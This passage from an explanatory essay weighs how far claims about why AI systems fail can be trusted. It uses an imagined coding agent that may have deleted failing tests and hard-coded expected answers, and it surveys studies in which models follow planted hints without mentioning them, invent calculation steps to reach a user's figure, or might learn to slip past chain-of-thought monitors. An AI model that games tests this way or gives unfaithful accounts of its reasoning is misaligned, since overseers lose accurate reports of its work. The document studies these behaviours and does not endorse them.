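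A more useful check is to search the rest of the agent's code for hard-coded answers, where a function returns the value a test expects instead of calculating it. Suppose the developer puts the probability of finding any at 0.6 if the agent has the habit, 0.05 if it misread the instruction and 0.02 if a tool failed.

| Candidate cause | Before the search | If she finds hard-coded answers | If she finds none |
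|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| Learned habit | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Tool error | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

Either result would be informative, and finding no hard-coded answers would make the misreading the most likely explanation again. The calculation assumes that, once the cause is known, which files were deleted has no bearing on whether the code contains hard-coded answers. If the two usually occur together for some other reason, the search provides weaker evidence. If she can still run the same agent on a restored copy of the project, she can learn more than from either check by giving it an unambiguous instruction and seeing whether it deletes the tests again.

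### When the true cause is not on the list

The developer's posteriors add up to 1 only because she assumed that one of her three candidates was true. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen based a well-known objection to inference to the best explanation on this problem. People can only compare hypotheses that somebody has thought of, so the one they choose may be "the best of a bad lot". Dellsén gives the example of Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann, who each defended a different theory of heredity in the nineteenth century. All three theories were wrong, and the chromosome theory, which explains heredity better, did not appear until the early twentieth century.

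In the case of the deleted tests, the project might contain a file of standing instructions that nobody has read for a year, with an instruction to remove broken tests before each release. The agent would then have understood its instructions correctly and followed them with working tools.

As a precaution, the developer could add "something else" to the list. Suppose she gives it a prior of 0.1 and scales the others down to make room. She also has to give it a likelihood, but "something else" doesn't lead her to expect anything in particular. If she chooses 0.05, the probability of the learned habit stays at about 0.50 and "something else" gets 0.03. If she chooses 0.9, which would be right for the forgotten instruction, "something else" becomes the most probable cause at 0.39 and the habit falls to 0.31. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same objection to catch-all hypotheses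 in science, which make no definite predictions and so would rank low as explanations even when true.

The habit is four-thirds as probable as the misreading whatever else is on the list, because the ratio (0.08 to 0.06) depends only on the priors and likelihoods of those two hypotheses. Dellsén concludes that ordinary inference to the best explanation can support comparative claims like this one but not, in general, claims about how probable a hypothesis is outright. An investigator can use a comparison to decide what to look into first, as when the doctor orders tests on the ligament rather than the muscle. But a comparison is not enough for a developer who has to decide whether to stop using the agent.

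People also seem to be bad at allowing for what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave students a diagram of the possible reasons a car won't start and asked how many of every 100 failures each one accounted for. Some students saw the full diagram, which had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Others saw versions with three of the main branches missing. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report that in one of these versions the share assigned to "other" should have risen from 0.078 to 0.468 to cover the missing causes, but it only doubled. The students gave most of the difference to the causes they could see. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly.

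Students may have overlooked causes missing from the diagram because they trusted it, and not simply because they forgot them. They could reasonably assume that whoever drew it had included the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested the diagram's credibility as one of three possible reasons for the effect. An engineer who fills in a company's incident form may trust the form in the same way. The 1978 experiments also found that splitting one branch into two made it seem more important. If a form has separate boxes for "misread system prompt" and "misread user message" but only one for "training", engineers will therefore tend to report misreading more often.

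Lipton replied to van Fraassen that nobody can rank hypotheses reliably without a stock of true background beliefs, and that people must have reached those beliefs by the same kind of inference. He concluded that if people are good at ranking hypotheses, they must also have been good at thinking of true ones. Dellsén answers that people can rank hypotheses well relative to false beliefs. For example, geologists mistakenly rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, partly because the geophysics of the time implied that continents could not move so fast. They ranked the theories sensibly given that geophysics.

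Another reply is Lipton's requirement that the best candidate be good enough. It would stop the woman in the kitchen from blaming the window just because she could think of nothing better. Dellsén doubts that it helps in the hard cases, since past scientists who accepted false theories presumably thought those theories were good enough too.

A more promising reply restricts when people may draw the conclusion. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, would allow the inference only once someone has justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, which usually happens late in an inquiry. Dellsén similarly requires an accumulation of evidence that would be hard to explain with any rival, and of failed attempts to find a better rival. By this standard, the developer has started an investigation but can't yet finish it. She has one advantage over Darwin,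 because only a limited number of instructions, files and tools could have affected a single run of an agent, and with enough patience she can go through most of them.

### Whether a satisfying story is likelier to be true

Lipton distinguishes the likeliest explanation from the loveliest, the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is almost certainly correct but not at all lovely. The same is true of "The agent deleted the tests because agents are unreliable." Lipton's main claim is that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. They prefer hypotheses that cover many facts, specify a mechanism or make the overall account simpler, and they judge such hypotheses more likely to be true.

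It is not obvious why lovelier explanations should be true more often, and Lipton himself asks why we should suppose that ours is "the loveliest of all possible worlds". He answers with David Hume's argument that no method of reasoning from past observations can be shown to be reliable without relying on such reasoning. The success of any other method would therefore be as mysterious as the success of choosing lovely explanations. That is a fair answer to someone who doubts all inference from experience, but the developer has a narrower worry about whether neat stories about coding agents have turned out to be true more often than untidy ones.

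Loveliness can also fail to separate a good hypothesis from a bad one. Dellsén recounts an example from Elliott (2021), *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, which disputes Lipton's view. One hypothesis for why we can see very distant stars is that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so their light has had time to reach us. Another is that the universe is under 10,000 years old and light used to travel much faster. Either hypothesis, if true, would make it perfectly understandable that we can see these stars. People reject the second because it conflicts with what they already know and because the speed of light has to be adjusted to make it work.

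Dellsén himself thinks that whether a feature such as simplicity points towards the truth depends on the subject. To illustrate a related account by the philosopher Marc Lange, he supposes that electronic devices in his home have usually stopped working because of a single faulty component. When the remote control fails, he has reason to expect a single fault again because of his experience with devices, not because simple stories are better in general. It seems right to treat AI failures the same way, giving a single cause a high prior probability if earlier failures of the same kind have had one.

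More detail makes a story more satisfying but can also make it less probable. "The agent deleted the failing tests out of habit" is at least as probable as "the agent deleted the failing tests out of habit and spread the deletions over several commits so that reviewers would miss them", because the longer story is true only when the shorter one is. Van Fraassen used this point against explanatory inference in general, arguing that better explanations contain more information and so have more ways of being false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this clearly holds only when one hypothesis adds to another. The point doesn't help us compare the habit with the tool error, because neither hypothesis adds to the other.

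The experimental evidence on explanatory reasoning is mixed. The same encyclopedia article describes work by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people greatly overrated simple explanations compared with complicated ones. It also describes experiments on revising probabilities, in which people who gave more weight to explanatory considerations tended to be more accurate. A preference for good explanations can evidently help, but people may not know when to stop applying it.

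Hindsight is a further problem, because investigators of a failure already know how things turned out. Studies covered in the encyclopedia article found that when people can think of an explanation for a possible event, they tend to overestimate how likely the event is. A developer who has just seen that only failing tests are missing can easily adjust her hypothesis about the habit to fit, and then count the resulting likelihood of 0.8 as support for it. Lipton thinks it rational to give more weight to data that a hypothesis predicted than to data it was built to accommodate. So before she searches for hard-coded answers, she should write down how likely they would be under each candidate explanation.

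Vivid causes also distort the priors. Slovic and colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters to estimate how many people die from each of 41 causes. The participants judged that accidents kill as many people as diseases, though diseases killed about 15 times as many. They also judged that homicide kills as many as stroke, though stroke killed about 11 times as many. Two newspapers examined in a related study ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease. The coverage may have shaped people's estimates, or the coverage and the estimates may both have reflected what people find important. Either way, a developer who has read many articles about AI systems that cheat, and none about faulty file tools, should be suspicious of her sense of which is more common.

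People are also too sure of such judgments. In one of the experiments, participants judged which of two causes of death was more frequent and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time.

### Whether the mechanic is interpreting too

The mechanic who swapped the battery saw that the car was dead with the old battery and started with the new one. He inferred that the flat battery had stopped the car from starting. A critic could say that every explanation depends on inference in this way. Harman's *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1973) treats inductive knowledge in general as inference to the best explanation. Several philosophers, including Harman and Lipton, have argued that we rely on the same kind of inference when we trust other people's word. When a friend says that the railway cancelled her train, her host believes her because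 the best explanation of her saying so is normally that she has good reason to think it true. An engineer who reads a log entry infers that the logging software was working. If any inferred claim about a cause counts as an interpretation, then every explanation is an interpretation.

A mechanic who seems simply to know the cause, without going through a list of alternatives, may still be inferring it, because much inference is too quick to notice. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, a book chapter on how scientists interpret experiments, describes someone who sees footprints on a beach and concludes that a person walked there. The chapter disputes other philosophers' view that the mind must first discard rivals such as radioactive decay in foot-shaped patches of sand. The observer may never have heard of radioactive decay, and only evidence about the case could show which rivals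 anyone had considered. This suggests asking which rivals someone has actually excluded, and how, rather than whether the conclusion felt like an inference.

On this view the mechanic and the host are both inferring, and they differ in degree. The mechanic has run a test that ruled out several rival causes. The chapter describes scientists ruling out rivals one experiment at a time. They might show that a rat could not have followed a scent trail through a maze, because somebody had cleaned the maze between trials, and then deal with another rival. Semmelweis did the same. He drew his first conclusion by comparing the two wards. He then had the students disinfect their hands, and the fever in the first ward declined.

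| Claim | Rivals excluded by a test | Rivals still open |
|---|---|---|
| The host: "The rain slowed her down." | None | A puncture, a late start |
| The friend: "The railway cancelled my train." | None | She overslept, or she waited at the wrong platform |
| The mechanic, after fitting a new battery | An empty tank, a burnt-out starter motor | A loose cable |
| The mechanic, after the car fails again with the old battery and tight cables | Those above, and a loose cable | A fault that happened to come and go at the same moments |

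Tests can also exclude rival explanations that nobody has thought of, which bears on van Fraassen's objection. If a mouse had chewed through the fuel line, a new battery would not have started the car, whether or not the mechanic had considered mice. The only rivals left are things that changed along with the battery, such as the cables he had to tighten. The developer's evidence differs from this in degree, but the difference can be very large. The fact that only failing tests disappeared counts against the candidates on the developer's list, but not against a forgotten instruction file.

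One drawback of the reply is that it gives up a sharp boundary. No fixed number of excluded rivals turns an interpretation into an explanation, and how many are enough depends on what is at stake. Counting them is also not enough, since excluding one serious rival is worth more than excluding ten absurd ones. The mechanic is clearly better off after his second test than after his first, because the second excludes everything the first did and the loose cable as well. Comparing his claim with an engineer's claim about a chatbot is harder, and may require estimating how probable each claim is.

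It also drops the assumption that explanations are better supported than interpretations. In the nineteenth century, the astronomers John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier each inferred that an unseen planet was causing Uranus to depart from its predicted orbit. They had no direct account of the planet, but they were right, and other astronomers soon found Neptune.

The friend's word does worst under the new measure. She was there, and her claim is an explanation by the ordinary definition, but no test has excluded any rival explanation, so the table puts her level with a host guessing from a wet coat. That seems too harsh, because people who were present usually know more. It is sensible to keep both measures. The kind of backing shows how a speaker came to make a claim, and the excluded rivals show how far we can rely on it. A witness's word can then count for a lot if there is reason to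 believe that she could observe the cause and is reporting it honestly.

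## When the system gives its own reasons

A friend who says the railway cancelled her train is reporting something she saw happen. If her host asks why she took the train rather than the bus, she will probably answer just as readily. But that answer describes a process in her own mind, which people can be wrong about without noticing.

When a customer asks a chatbot why it refused a refund, it readily answers. This answer is a self-report, meaning whatever a model says about why it did something. A self-report is a direct account only if the model is in a position to know the cause. Otherwise it is one more piece of evidence, and anyone who uses it to name a cause is interpreting.

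The timing of a self-report matters. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model reads it back while producing every later token, so the text is part of the process as well as a description of it. The reply to "why did you do that?" comes from a new computation after the decision. This computation can draw on the transcript and on what the network computed earlier, but it isn't guaranteed to use whatever led to the decision. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) calls an explanation "introspective" if its information comes from the process that made the decision, and a "post-hoc rationalisation" if it comes from a system with no more information than an outside observer. The paper warns that users may be unable to tell which kind they have.

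### People who give the wrong reasons in good faith

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the experimenters asked why, shoppers pointed to qualities such as the knit. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have influenced them.

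In another of their experiments, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", then named a detergent. Across several tasks like this, the relevant word pairs raised the share of expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students rarely mentioned the word pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe why they chose something, but infer it from common ideas about what causes such choices. They also reported that outsiders who only heard a situation described gave much the same reasons as the people who had been in it. If they were right, many of the reasons people give for their own choices are interpretations, even though they sound like first-hand reports. Psychologists call it confabulation when someone sincerely gives a reason that did not produce their behaviour.

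In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the switches. Some gave reasons that applied only to the wrong photograph, such as earrings that the woman they had picked wasn't wearing. This effect is known as choice blindness.

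Critics have disputed how much these experiments show. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers probably examined the stockings one after another from left to right and tended to favour the latest pair. If so, position mattered only because it set the order of comparison, and a shopper who denied choosing by position was right. She may even have felt that the last pair was smoother, in which case her answer describes a real step in the process but not what caused it.

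The detergent result has a different weakness. If the word pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%, the probability that they were necessary for a given expected answer could be as low as 0.5, by the calculation used earlier for the support bot. Up to half of the students who gave the expected answer might have given it anyway, and for them "my mother uses it" could be true.

Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants describe in detail how they had chosen. After these interviews, participants noticed 80% of the switches. So people seem to have more access to how they made a choice than the original experiments suggest, if someone asks carefully and soon enough.

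### Hints that models follow without mentioning them

Researchers can run similar experiments on language models by planting a cause and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts in which, for instance, the correct answer to every worked example was (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and gave other reasons for choosing it.

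Anthropic extended this work in 2025 to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

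Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model changed its answer to the one in the hint, which happened 10,276 times. A self-report is faithful if it names the factors that produced the output, which here meant acknowledging the hint. By the main measure, 69.7% of the chains of thought in these cases acknowledged it, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

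The results also depended on the kind of hint and the method of judging. In the main method, Claude Sonnet 4 classified whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The other method first searched for telltale words and used a panel of three models only if it found none.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, by the main judge | Acknowledged, by word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
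| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from a key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods, a word search and a judge, differ most in cases involving the professor. A chain of thought that mentions the professor and then appears to derive the answer independently would pass the word search, but a judge could reasonably decide that it hides the professor's influence. So whether a self-report is faithful can also be a matter of interpretation.

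Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, while Anthropic's was 39%. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judges used different standards. Any single pair of runs is also unreliable, because a model that changes its answer by chance will sometimes choose the hinted one and then count as unfaithful for not mentioning a hint that had no effect.

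A simple word search also found the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but in only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. But they may simply have given short replies that left out most of their reasoning, because the prompt asked them to select an answer. In either case, a customer who sees only the final reply has much less evidence of why the model gave its answer than an engineer who can read the chain of thought.

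In October 2026, Dhoot, Hao and Roe tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. They used science questions that each model could usually answer correctly, so following a hint usually meant giving up a right answer. All eleven models followed a simple hint, an answer placed in a tag beside the question, more often than chance. GPT-5.5 gave the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint 38 percentage points more often than it gave that answer when there was no hint. For GPT-OSS-120B the difference was only 3 points. How often a model followed hints did not predict how often it failed to acknowledge them.

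Dhoot and colleagues also tested one open model, OLMo-3, at four stages of its training. After it was trained to imitate example answers, it followed hints most often but also acknowledged doing so most openly. It would often work out the right answer, write that the hint conflicted with it, and then write that it was going with the hint. After the next stage, which trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it followed fewer hints. When it did follow one, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present that argument as its own. This resembles what the shoppers did with the stockings, though calling it confabulation in a model implies nothing about sincerity.

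### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Hint experiments show that a self-report leaves something out. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic also compared a self-report with the computation it was supposed to describe. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

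The researchers found two processes running in parallel inside the network. One estimated the rough size of the answer, near 92. The other worked out the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. To check that the last-digit process mattered, they used a journal citation in which the same process helped the model predict the year 1995. They replaced the internal pattern for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", and the prediction changed to 1998.

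The self-report was partly right, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9, but the researchers found no sign of a carried 1. They point out that the model learned to add and learned to describe addition through different parts of its training, so there is no reason for the two to match. Its training text included many descriptions of the school method and none of what this network does. The self-report does prove that 95 is correct, but as an account of how the model got there, it is an interpretation that anyone who had been to school could have offered.

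The same researchers gave the model a harder calculation, 5 times the cosine of a large number, and told it that the user had already got 4. The model wrote out steps as if it were calculating, but worked backwards from the user's figure to find a cosine that would produce it. When the researchers changed the user's figure, the steps changed to reach the new one. When the problem was an easy square root, the model got the right value whatever the user suggested.

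### When the model needs to write its reasoning down

The model could invent a cosine because it didn't need the written steps to reach the user's answer. In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues argued that a chain of thought is more trustworthy when the model can't do the task without it. A network can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token. If following a hint takes more than that, the model has to write down some of its working, where an engineer can see it.

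Dhoot and colleagues tested this by replacing the simple hint with one that the model had to calculate, such as an arithmetic expression whose result indicated an answer. For most models, the rate of following the hint without acknowledging it was then barely above chance. GPT-5.5's excess over chance fell from 38 points to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the difficult hints, but acknowledged nearly all of them. These results support the argument, but the experiment can't distinguish between two reasons a model may have ignored a difficult hint: it couldn't work the hint out, or it was less willing to follow a hint once it had to reason about it openly.

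An engineer also can't tell from the task alone whether the model needs to write anything down. Dhoot and colleagues compared models' accuracy with a chain of thought to their accuracy when they had to answer at once. For hints that required multiplying long numbers, the chain of thought raised accuracy by 0.44 to 0.56 for GPT-5.5 but by at most 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.8, which could do most of the multiplication without writing it out. Someone who relies on chains of thought would need to repeat the measurement for each new model.

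The models often mentioned a hint even when they could have followed it silently. For every combination of model and type of calculation, they followed the hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time. But nobody had told them to hide anything, and Dhoot and colleagues warn that models might stop being open about hints if training rewards them for getting past a monitor.

Even a chain of thought that the model needed to reach its answer explains only part of what it did. If a chatbot has to write out a currency conversion to calculate a £43.20 refund, the text is good evidence of how it arrived at that amount, but it may leave out why the chatbot decided to issue a refund at all.

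### Whether the model uses the cause when it explains

Suppose a model's self-report leaves out a hint that we know changed its answer. The computation that produced the self-report may never have used the hint, or it may have used it without naming it. In September 2026 Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tried to find out which by separating three claims that people run together when they say a model knows why it answered:

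1. Information about the cause is present in the activations while the model explains itself.
2. Changing the activations at a certain place in the network changes the explanation.
3. Replacing the internal trace of the actual cause with the trace of another cause moves the explanation towards what it would have been under that other cause, and does so by more than a comparable change unrelated to either.

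Only the third is what Eftekharizadeh calls causal access. If the hint is still in the prompt, information about it will be in the activations whether or not the explanation uses that information. And a place in the network may affect the explanation only because the model needs that place to write fluent text.

The experiment used 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a sentence saying an expert had concluded that a particular wrong answer was correct. That sentence made three small models choose the wrong answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The models then had to complete a sentence about why they had chosen it. They attributed the choice to the expert in 0.4%, 1.8% and 6.4% of cases.

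Eftekharizadeh then looked for causal access using three common kinds of evidence, each with a control that would show it to be misleading.

| Apparent evidence of access | What else could produce it | Result that would count against access |
|---|---|---|
| A few parts of the network carry most of the hint's effect on the explanation | Those parts matter for any text | Similar parts, chosen without regard to the hint, carry as much |
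| Copying activations from the answer into the explanation changes it | Any foreign activations would change it | Activations from a run with a different hint change it equally |
| A pattern in the activations shows which answer the expert named | The information is present but unused | Editing a pattern fitted to scrambled labels has a similar effect |

None of the evidence was convincing in these three models. The parts of the network that seemed most important did not differ clearly enough from randomly chosen ones. Copying activations from the original answer moved the explanation by 0.194 on the paper's scale, but copying them from a run with a different hint moved it by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on which answer the expert had named.

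The third kind of evidence, which looked strongest, was a pattern in the activations that identified the expert's answer almost perfectly in all three models. But even in the model where editing this pattern had the most effect, the edit moved the explanation only 0.28% as far as changing the hint would have. Editing a pattern fitted to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect. A fourth model passed one of the tests, but the edit that passed was roughly three to twelve times as large as the edits it was compared with, which could account for the result.

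Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these tests have not established access. The models may have used the hint through a route the tests missed. They were also small, with at most 8 billion weights, and wrote no chain of thought, so larger models could behave differently. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a self-report as testimony just because the relevant information was somewhere in the network when the model produced it.

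### Evidence that models can report on themselves

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reviews several other experiments, which suggest that models do have some access to their own workings. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model that had the same information about the first. The first model may have done this by in effect running through the task again. Even so, an outsider couldn't do that as well.

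In 2025 Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different considerations. The models then reported the weights accurately. Common sense would not have helped them, because the weights were random. Singh and colleagues note that the models may have been recalling a stored fact about themselves rather than observing a decision as they made it. Similarly, a person who knows she always buys the cheapest detergent is probably right about today's purchase, but she is applying a general claim to a single case.

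Also in 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He added the internal pattern for a concept to Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Sometimes it did, and it could name the concept. A model guessing from the text could not have done this, because the text had not changed.

To test what the models were detecting, Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Two open models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often reported an injected thought in this condition too. The models also failed to distinguish an injected concept from a prompted one when given both as options. So they may have been detecting only that something was unusual. The researchers could not run the experiment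 on the Claude model that Lindsey had used, and they don't claim that models lack introspection.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contains stronger evidence. The researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Before it answered, they could see an internal pattern for "soccer", and Claude said soccer. When they replaced this pattern with the one for "rugby", it said rugby. The self-report therefore came from the internal pattern, as it should if the model is reporting what it has picked. But Claude reported only which sport it had picked, and most questions about a failure are about why the system did what it did.

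Anthropic also found that the patterns Claude can report in this way make up less than a tenth of its internal activity. In one test, the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French but, when asked to continue it, wrote fluent Spanish. Its report and its writing evidently drew on different parts of the network. This may also be why Claude can report a sport it has just picked but gives a textbook answer about how it adds, since a practised skill leaves little that it can report.

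### Testing a self-report

An investigator can treat the reason a model gives for a failure as a possible cause and test it, without first deciding whether models can introspect. This is safer than trusting it, as Anthropic found when it stopped relying on a belief Claude had stated about one of its failures in 2026.

The most useful test of a stated reason is to remove it from the input. Suppose a customer returns a jacket two weeks late, mentioning a broken zip and adding that she has shopped there for ten years. The chatbot wrongly approves a refund, and when an engineer asks why, it cites the broken zip. The engineer replays the conversation 100 times unchanged, 100 times with a harmless sentence replacing the one about the zip, and 100 times with a harmless sentence replacing the one about the ten years.

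| Version of the customer's message | Refunds in 100 replays |
|---|---|
| Original | 38 |
| No broken zip | 36 |
| No ten years of custom | 5 |

If the self-report were right, removing the sentence about the zip would have prevented most of the refunds, but it prevented hardly any. Removing the sentence about the customer's loyalty, which the chatbot never mentioned, made a large difference. If the results had been reversed, the engineer could say that the broken zip was probably necessary for the refund. That would be an explanation, but it would be based on her test rather than the chatbot's word. She should also remove both sentences together, in case either is enough by itself to produce the refund, like the flat battery and the burnt-out starter motor.

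*Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes a systematic version of this test. The researchers changed one fact at a time in a question and compared each fact's effect on the answer with the importance the model's explanations gave it. In one medical question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations always mentioned the patient's vital signs and never the patient's mental state, although changing the mental state affected its answers more. Its faithfulness score on that question was −0.27, and GPT-4o's was 0.13.

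An easier test is to ask again in different words. The engineer might ask what would have led the chatbot to refuse, or suggest a false reason and see whether it agrees. If it cites the zip when she asks neutrally but the customer's polite tone when she mentions politeness, neither answer deserves much weight. Singh and colleagues found that models' answers about their own states changed with the wording of the task, and used two versions of their prompts for this reason. Consistent answers prove less than inconsistent ones, since a model that has learned the textbook account of addition may repeat it however someone asks.

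It also helps to check whether an outsider could have given the same reasons. Nisbett and Wilson compared their participants with people who had only heard about the situation. An engineer can similarly give the transcript, without the chatbot's self-report, to a colleague or another model and ask what went wrong. Suppose she has established the causes of 50 wrong refunds by replaying them. If the chatbot named the right cause in 30 cases and the outsider in 29, the chatbot's reports are fairly useful but show no sign of drawing on anything beyond the transcript. If the chatbot was right in 45 cases and the outsider still in 29, its reports probably draw on information that isn't in the transcript.

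Singh and colleagues used this comparison to re-examine a study in which models seemed to read their own activations. Given example sentences labelled according to those activations, the models correctly labelled new ones. But simple classifiers given only the words of each sentence did as well or better. When the researchers used labels unrelated to a sentence's meaning, the models did little better than they would have by always picking the more common label. Siyuan Song and colleagues set a stricter standard in 2025, requiring a model's report to be more reliable than anything an outsider could work out with the same or less computation.

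## What methods for looking inside a model can show

An engineer who has a model's weights does not have to rely on the model's descriptions of itself. She can read the numbers inside it, or change them and see what happens. Researchers have built many tools for this. They call some explanation methods and others interpretation methods, but they use the two words in conflicting ways.

### Four ways to use the two words

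In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Broniatowski (2021) distinguishes an explanation of how an output came about from an interpretation of what it means to the person who has to act on it. When a car's check-engine light comes on, the explanation is that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

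Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, treat interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. In their view, a full description of a network's weights and input already explains the output, even if its complexity makes the explanation harder to follow.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose definitions Broniatowski quotes, is mainly interested in how people build models. She calls a model interpretable if it has a form that people can use directly, or that fits what they know about the subject. She uses "explanation" for a second model that someone builds afterwards to account for a black box.

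Zhong (2026) distinguishes interpreting from explaining in *GFGE*, a framework for describing explanation methods. An analyst interprets by making sense of evidence, and explains by giving someone else an account of it.

| | Explanation | Interpretation | In the terms used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broniatowski, for NIST | How the output came about | What the output means for the user | The first is a claim about a cause and still needs backing. The second is not about causes. |
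| Erasmus and colleagues | An account of the output, however complex | Turning that account into a more understandable one | Both accounts can be explanations, if the simpler one is still true. |
| Rudin | A second model that accounts for a black box | A model that people can read directly | The readable model provides a direct account. The second model provides an interpretation until someone tests it. |
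| Zhong | Giving someone an account | Making sense of evidence | An interpretation is still an interpretation after someone passes it on. |

The host who tells the table that rain slowed his guest down is explaining in Zhong's sense, even though his only evidence is a wet coat. Zhong adds that an account of an association is not automatically a causal account. Most of the tools below produce what looks like a causal account, so it is worth asking what evidence supports each one.

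### Dividing a score among the inputs

Feature attribution methods give each input a share of the credit for an output. Suppose a shop's model scores refund requests for fraud risk from 0 to 1, and one request scores 0.9. The customer opened her account this week (A), and the item is expensive (B). An engineer runs the model with both facts, with A alone, with B alone, and with neither, replacing each omitted fact with an ordinary value.

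| Account | Item | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Five years old | Cheap | 0.2 |
| New | Cheap | 0.5 |
| Five years old | Expensive | 0.3 |
| New | Expensive | 0.9 |

The Shapley value, which came up earlier as a way to divide a failure between two steps, averages what each fact adds over every order in which the engineer could put the facts in:

A: ½ × [(0.5 − 0.2) + (0.9 − 0.3)] = 0.45

B: ½ × [(0.3 − 0.2) + (0.9 − 0.5)] = 0.25

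The two shares add up to 0.7, which is the gap between 0.2 and 0.9. The new account alone adds 0.3, and the expensive item alone adds 0.1. The remaining 0.3 appears only when both are present, and the formula splits it equally between them.

With 20 facts, an exact calculation would need more than a million combinations, so people use software such as SHAP to estimate the shares. A typical SHAP chart shows a baseline value, each input's contribution and the final prediction.

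The engineer changed the inputs and watched the score, so she can explain part of what happened. The new account raised this score, compared with a five-year-old one. But the shares of credit don't show which inputs pass the but-for test. Suppose the shop refuses any request that scores above 0.4. With a five-year-old account, this request would have scored 0.3 and gone through. With a cheap item, it would have scored 0.5, and the shop would still have refused it. Only the account passes the but-for test, although the item has more than a third of the credit.

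The shares also depend on the baseline. Suppose the engineer compares the new account with a month-old one instead, and the model gives month-old accounts 0.4 for a cheap item and 0.7 for an expensive one. The new account's share drops to 0.15 and the expensive item's share rises to 0.35, so the order reverses. Both calculations are correct, but the first compares this customer with an established customer and the second with a fairly recent one. As with the flat battery, the answer depends on the contrast in the question, so readers of a chart with no stated baseline have to guess the contrast.

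The shares also don't show why the model learned to treat new accounts as a sign of fraud. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, sorts explanations by what they explain and what they use to explain it, and points out that the usual methods explain outputs without referring to training. Fraudsters may really have opened new accounts more often, or the staff who labelled the training examples may have been suspicious of newcomers. In either case, the model could give the same four scores. To find out, the engineer would have to look at the training data.

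She also shouldn't treat the shares as causes of fraud. Schuster and Boge (2025) say in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that SHAP does not generally establish causal relations, but that people can sometimes use it to find possible causes and then test them.

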